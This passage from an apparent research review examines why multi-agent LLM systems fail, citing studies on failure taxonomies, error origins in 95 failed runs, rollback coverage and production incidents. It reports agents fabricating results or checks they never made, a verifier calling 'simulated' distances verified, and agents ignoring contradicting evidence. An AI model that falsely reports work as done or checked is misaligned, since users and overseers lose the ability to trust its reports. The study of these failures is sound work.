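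*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), the study behind the MAST collection, sorts failures into 14 types. It covers runs from seven frameworks on more than 200 tasks, which six human experts helped analyze. Problems with the specification made up 41.8% of the failures, misalignment between agents 36.9% and poor verification 21.3%. Three annotators at first agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, with a score of 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. After they refined the definitions of the types, the score rose to 0.88.

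None of the 14 types is a stale or dirty read. The misalignment category includes agents that withhold information and agents that ignore what another agent told them. Either behavior could leave an agent working from an old value, but the labels don't show whether it did. Yang and colleagues therefore go beyond what the annotators looked for when they interpret this category as a concurrency problem.

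*S-Bus* cites the same study for the share of LangGraph failures that come from inconsistent state. That figure is unreliable because LangGraph isn't one of the study's seven frameworks, "consistency errors" isn't one of its categories, and its runs came from benchmarks, not from production as *S-Bus* states.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a Claude model read 95 failed runs in full to find where each error began. The runs were mostly of agents answering research questions on the web. The typical error began less than a fifth of the way through the run and became visible much later.

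In 25 runs, the original error was a fabrication, such as an agent reporting a result it had never looked up or a check it had never made. A's record "copy complete and checked" would be a fabrication if A had skipped the check. In 11 runs, the error began in messages, handoffs or other shared state. In ten of these, a manager agent gave its team a garbled or entirely different task. Waiting would not have helped these teams, because the manager had nothing to add or withdraw.

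In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 60 of those no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned the evidence, though in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

However, the sample contains only failures. If agents in other runs noticed the evidence and corrected themselves, those runs probably succeeded and were left out. So we can't conclude that agents ignore contradictory evidence nine times out of ten. The annotations also come from a language model, and no one has checked whether human readers agree with them. In the runs where a human had labeled the decisive mistake, the model placed the start of the error within one step of that label 59% of the time.

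With those reservations, the study suggests that reading again before acting may matter more than waiting longer. According to the annotations, checking beliefs against the actual environment could have addressed 43% of the errors, and an independent judge reading the unused evidence could have addressed 74%. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs, because in most of the others the plan or the task description was wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues didn't rerun any task with these controls, so the percentages are judgements about what might have worked.

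They also found records that no agent had written. In 26 of 58 runs from one collection, a content filter at the model provider stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of those runs, the surrounding software still printed a "final answer". The collection's human annotators had blamed some other agent for 21 of these 25 failures. This finding comes from a simple text search, so it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Another agent reading such an answer would need to know its source, because the text alone wouldn't show that the run had crashed.

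### How much of the literature covers rollback

If agents act on a bad record, someone has to undo the results. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions and records which operations each work covers.

| Operation | Works out of 435 |
|---|---|
| Retrieving records | 269 |
| Writing records | 200 |
| Auditing | 88 |
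| Forgetting | 66 |
| Rolling back | 27 |

Only 27 of the 435 works (6%) offer a way to roll back decisions that depended on stored information. None reports how often recovery succeeded after a record was corrupted, or what resources it required.

The count describes what researchers write about, so we can't infer from it what share of deployed systems offer rollback. The 435 works include benchmarks, surveys and older papers on human memory, which wouldn't be expected to offer it. But Ding and colleagues searched specifically for rollback and related topics, so a neutral sample of the same literature might contain even less of it. They call their figures scoping estimates.

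The missing recovery results are the more serious gap. A team that wants to let agents act early needs to know how reliably it can repair the damage, and it can't learn that from a paper that only offers a rollback function. Cordon's 15 recovery trials show that recovery can be tested, although they covered failed changes to files and not false records that other agents had already used.

### Losses in production

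None of these studies contains a first-hand account of an agent causing a production loss by acting on an unconfirmed shared record. This is not evidence that such losses are rare, because the studies were unlikely to find any. The pull-request studies did not follow changes past the merge, and the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined took place in sandboxes, with no effects on outside systems.

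*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) mentions a catalogue of 63 production incidents, which it describes as cases of excessive token use, runaway loops, exhausted budgets and endless retries. An endless retry could start with a conflict over a shared record, but the description doesn't attribute any of the incidents to one.

The closest first-hand reports describe lost work. Chroma's agents abandoned finished research after conflicts over wiki pages, and users of deer-flow saw their to-do lists disappear. No agent in either case did damage by relying on information that later proved false.

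A company might also fail to recognize the cause of an incident like the deletion of the orders table. It would see that an agent had deleted a table and would probably record the cause as a bad command or a missing backup. To trace the loss to A's record, an investigator would need the kind of evidence the CAVERT researchers removed from their logs, such as proof that B's action depended on the record.
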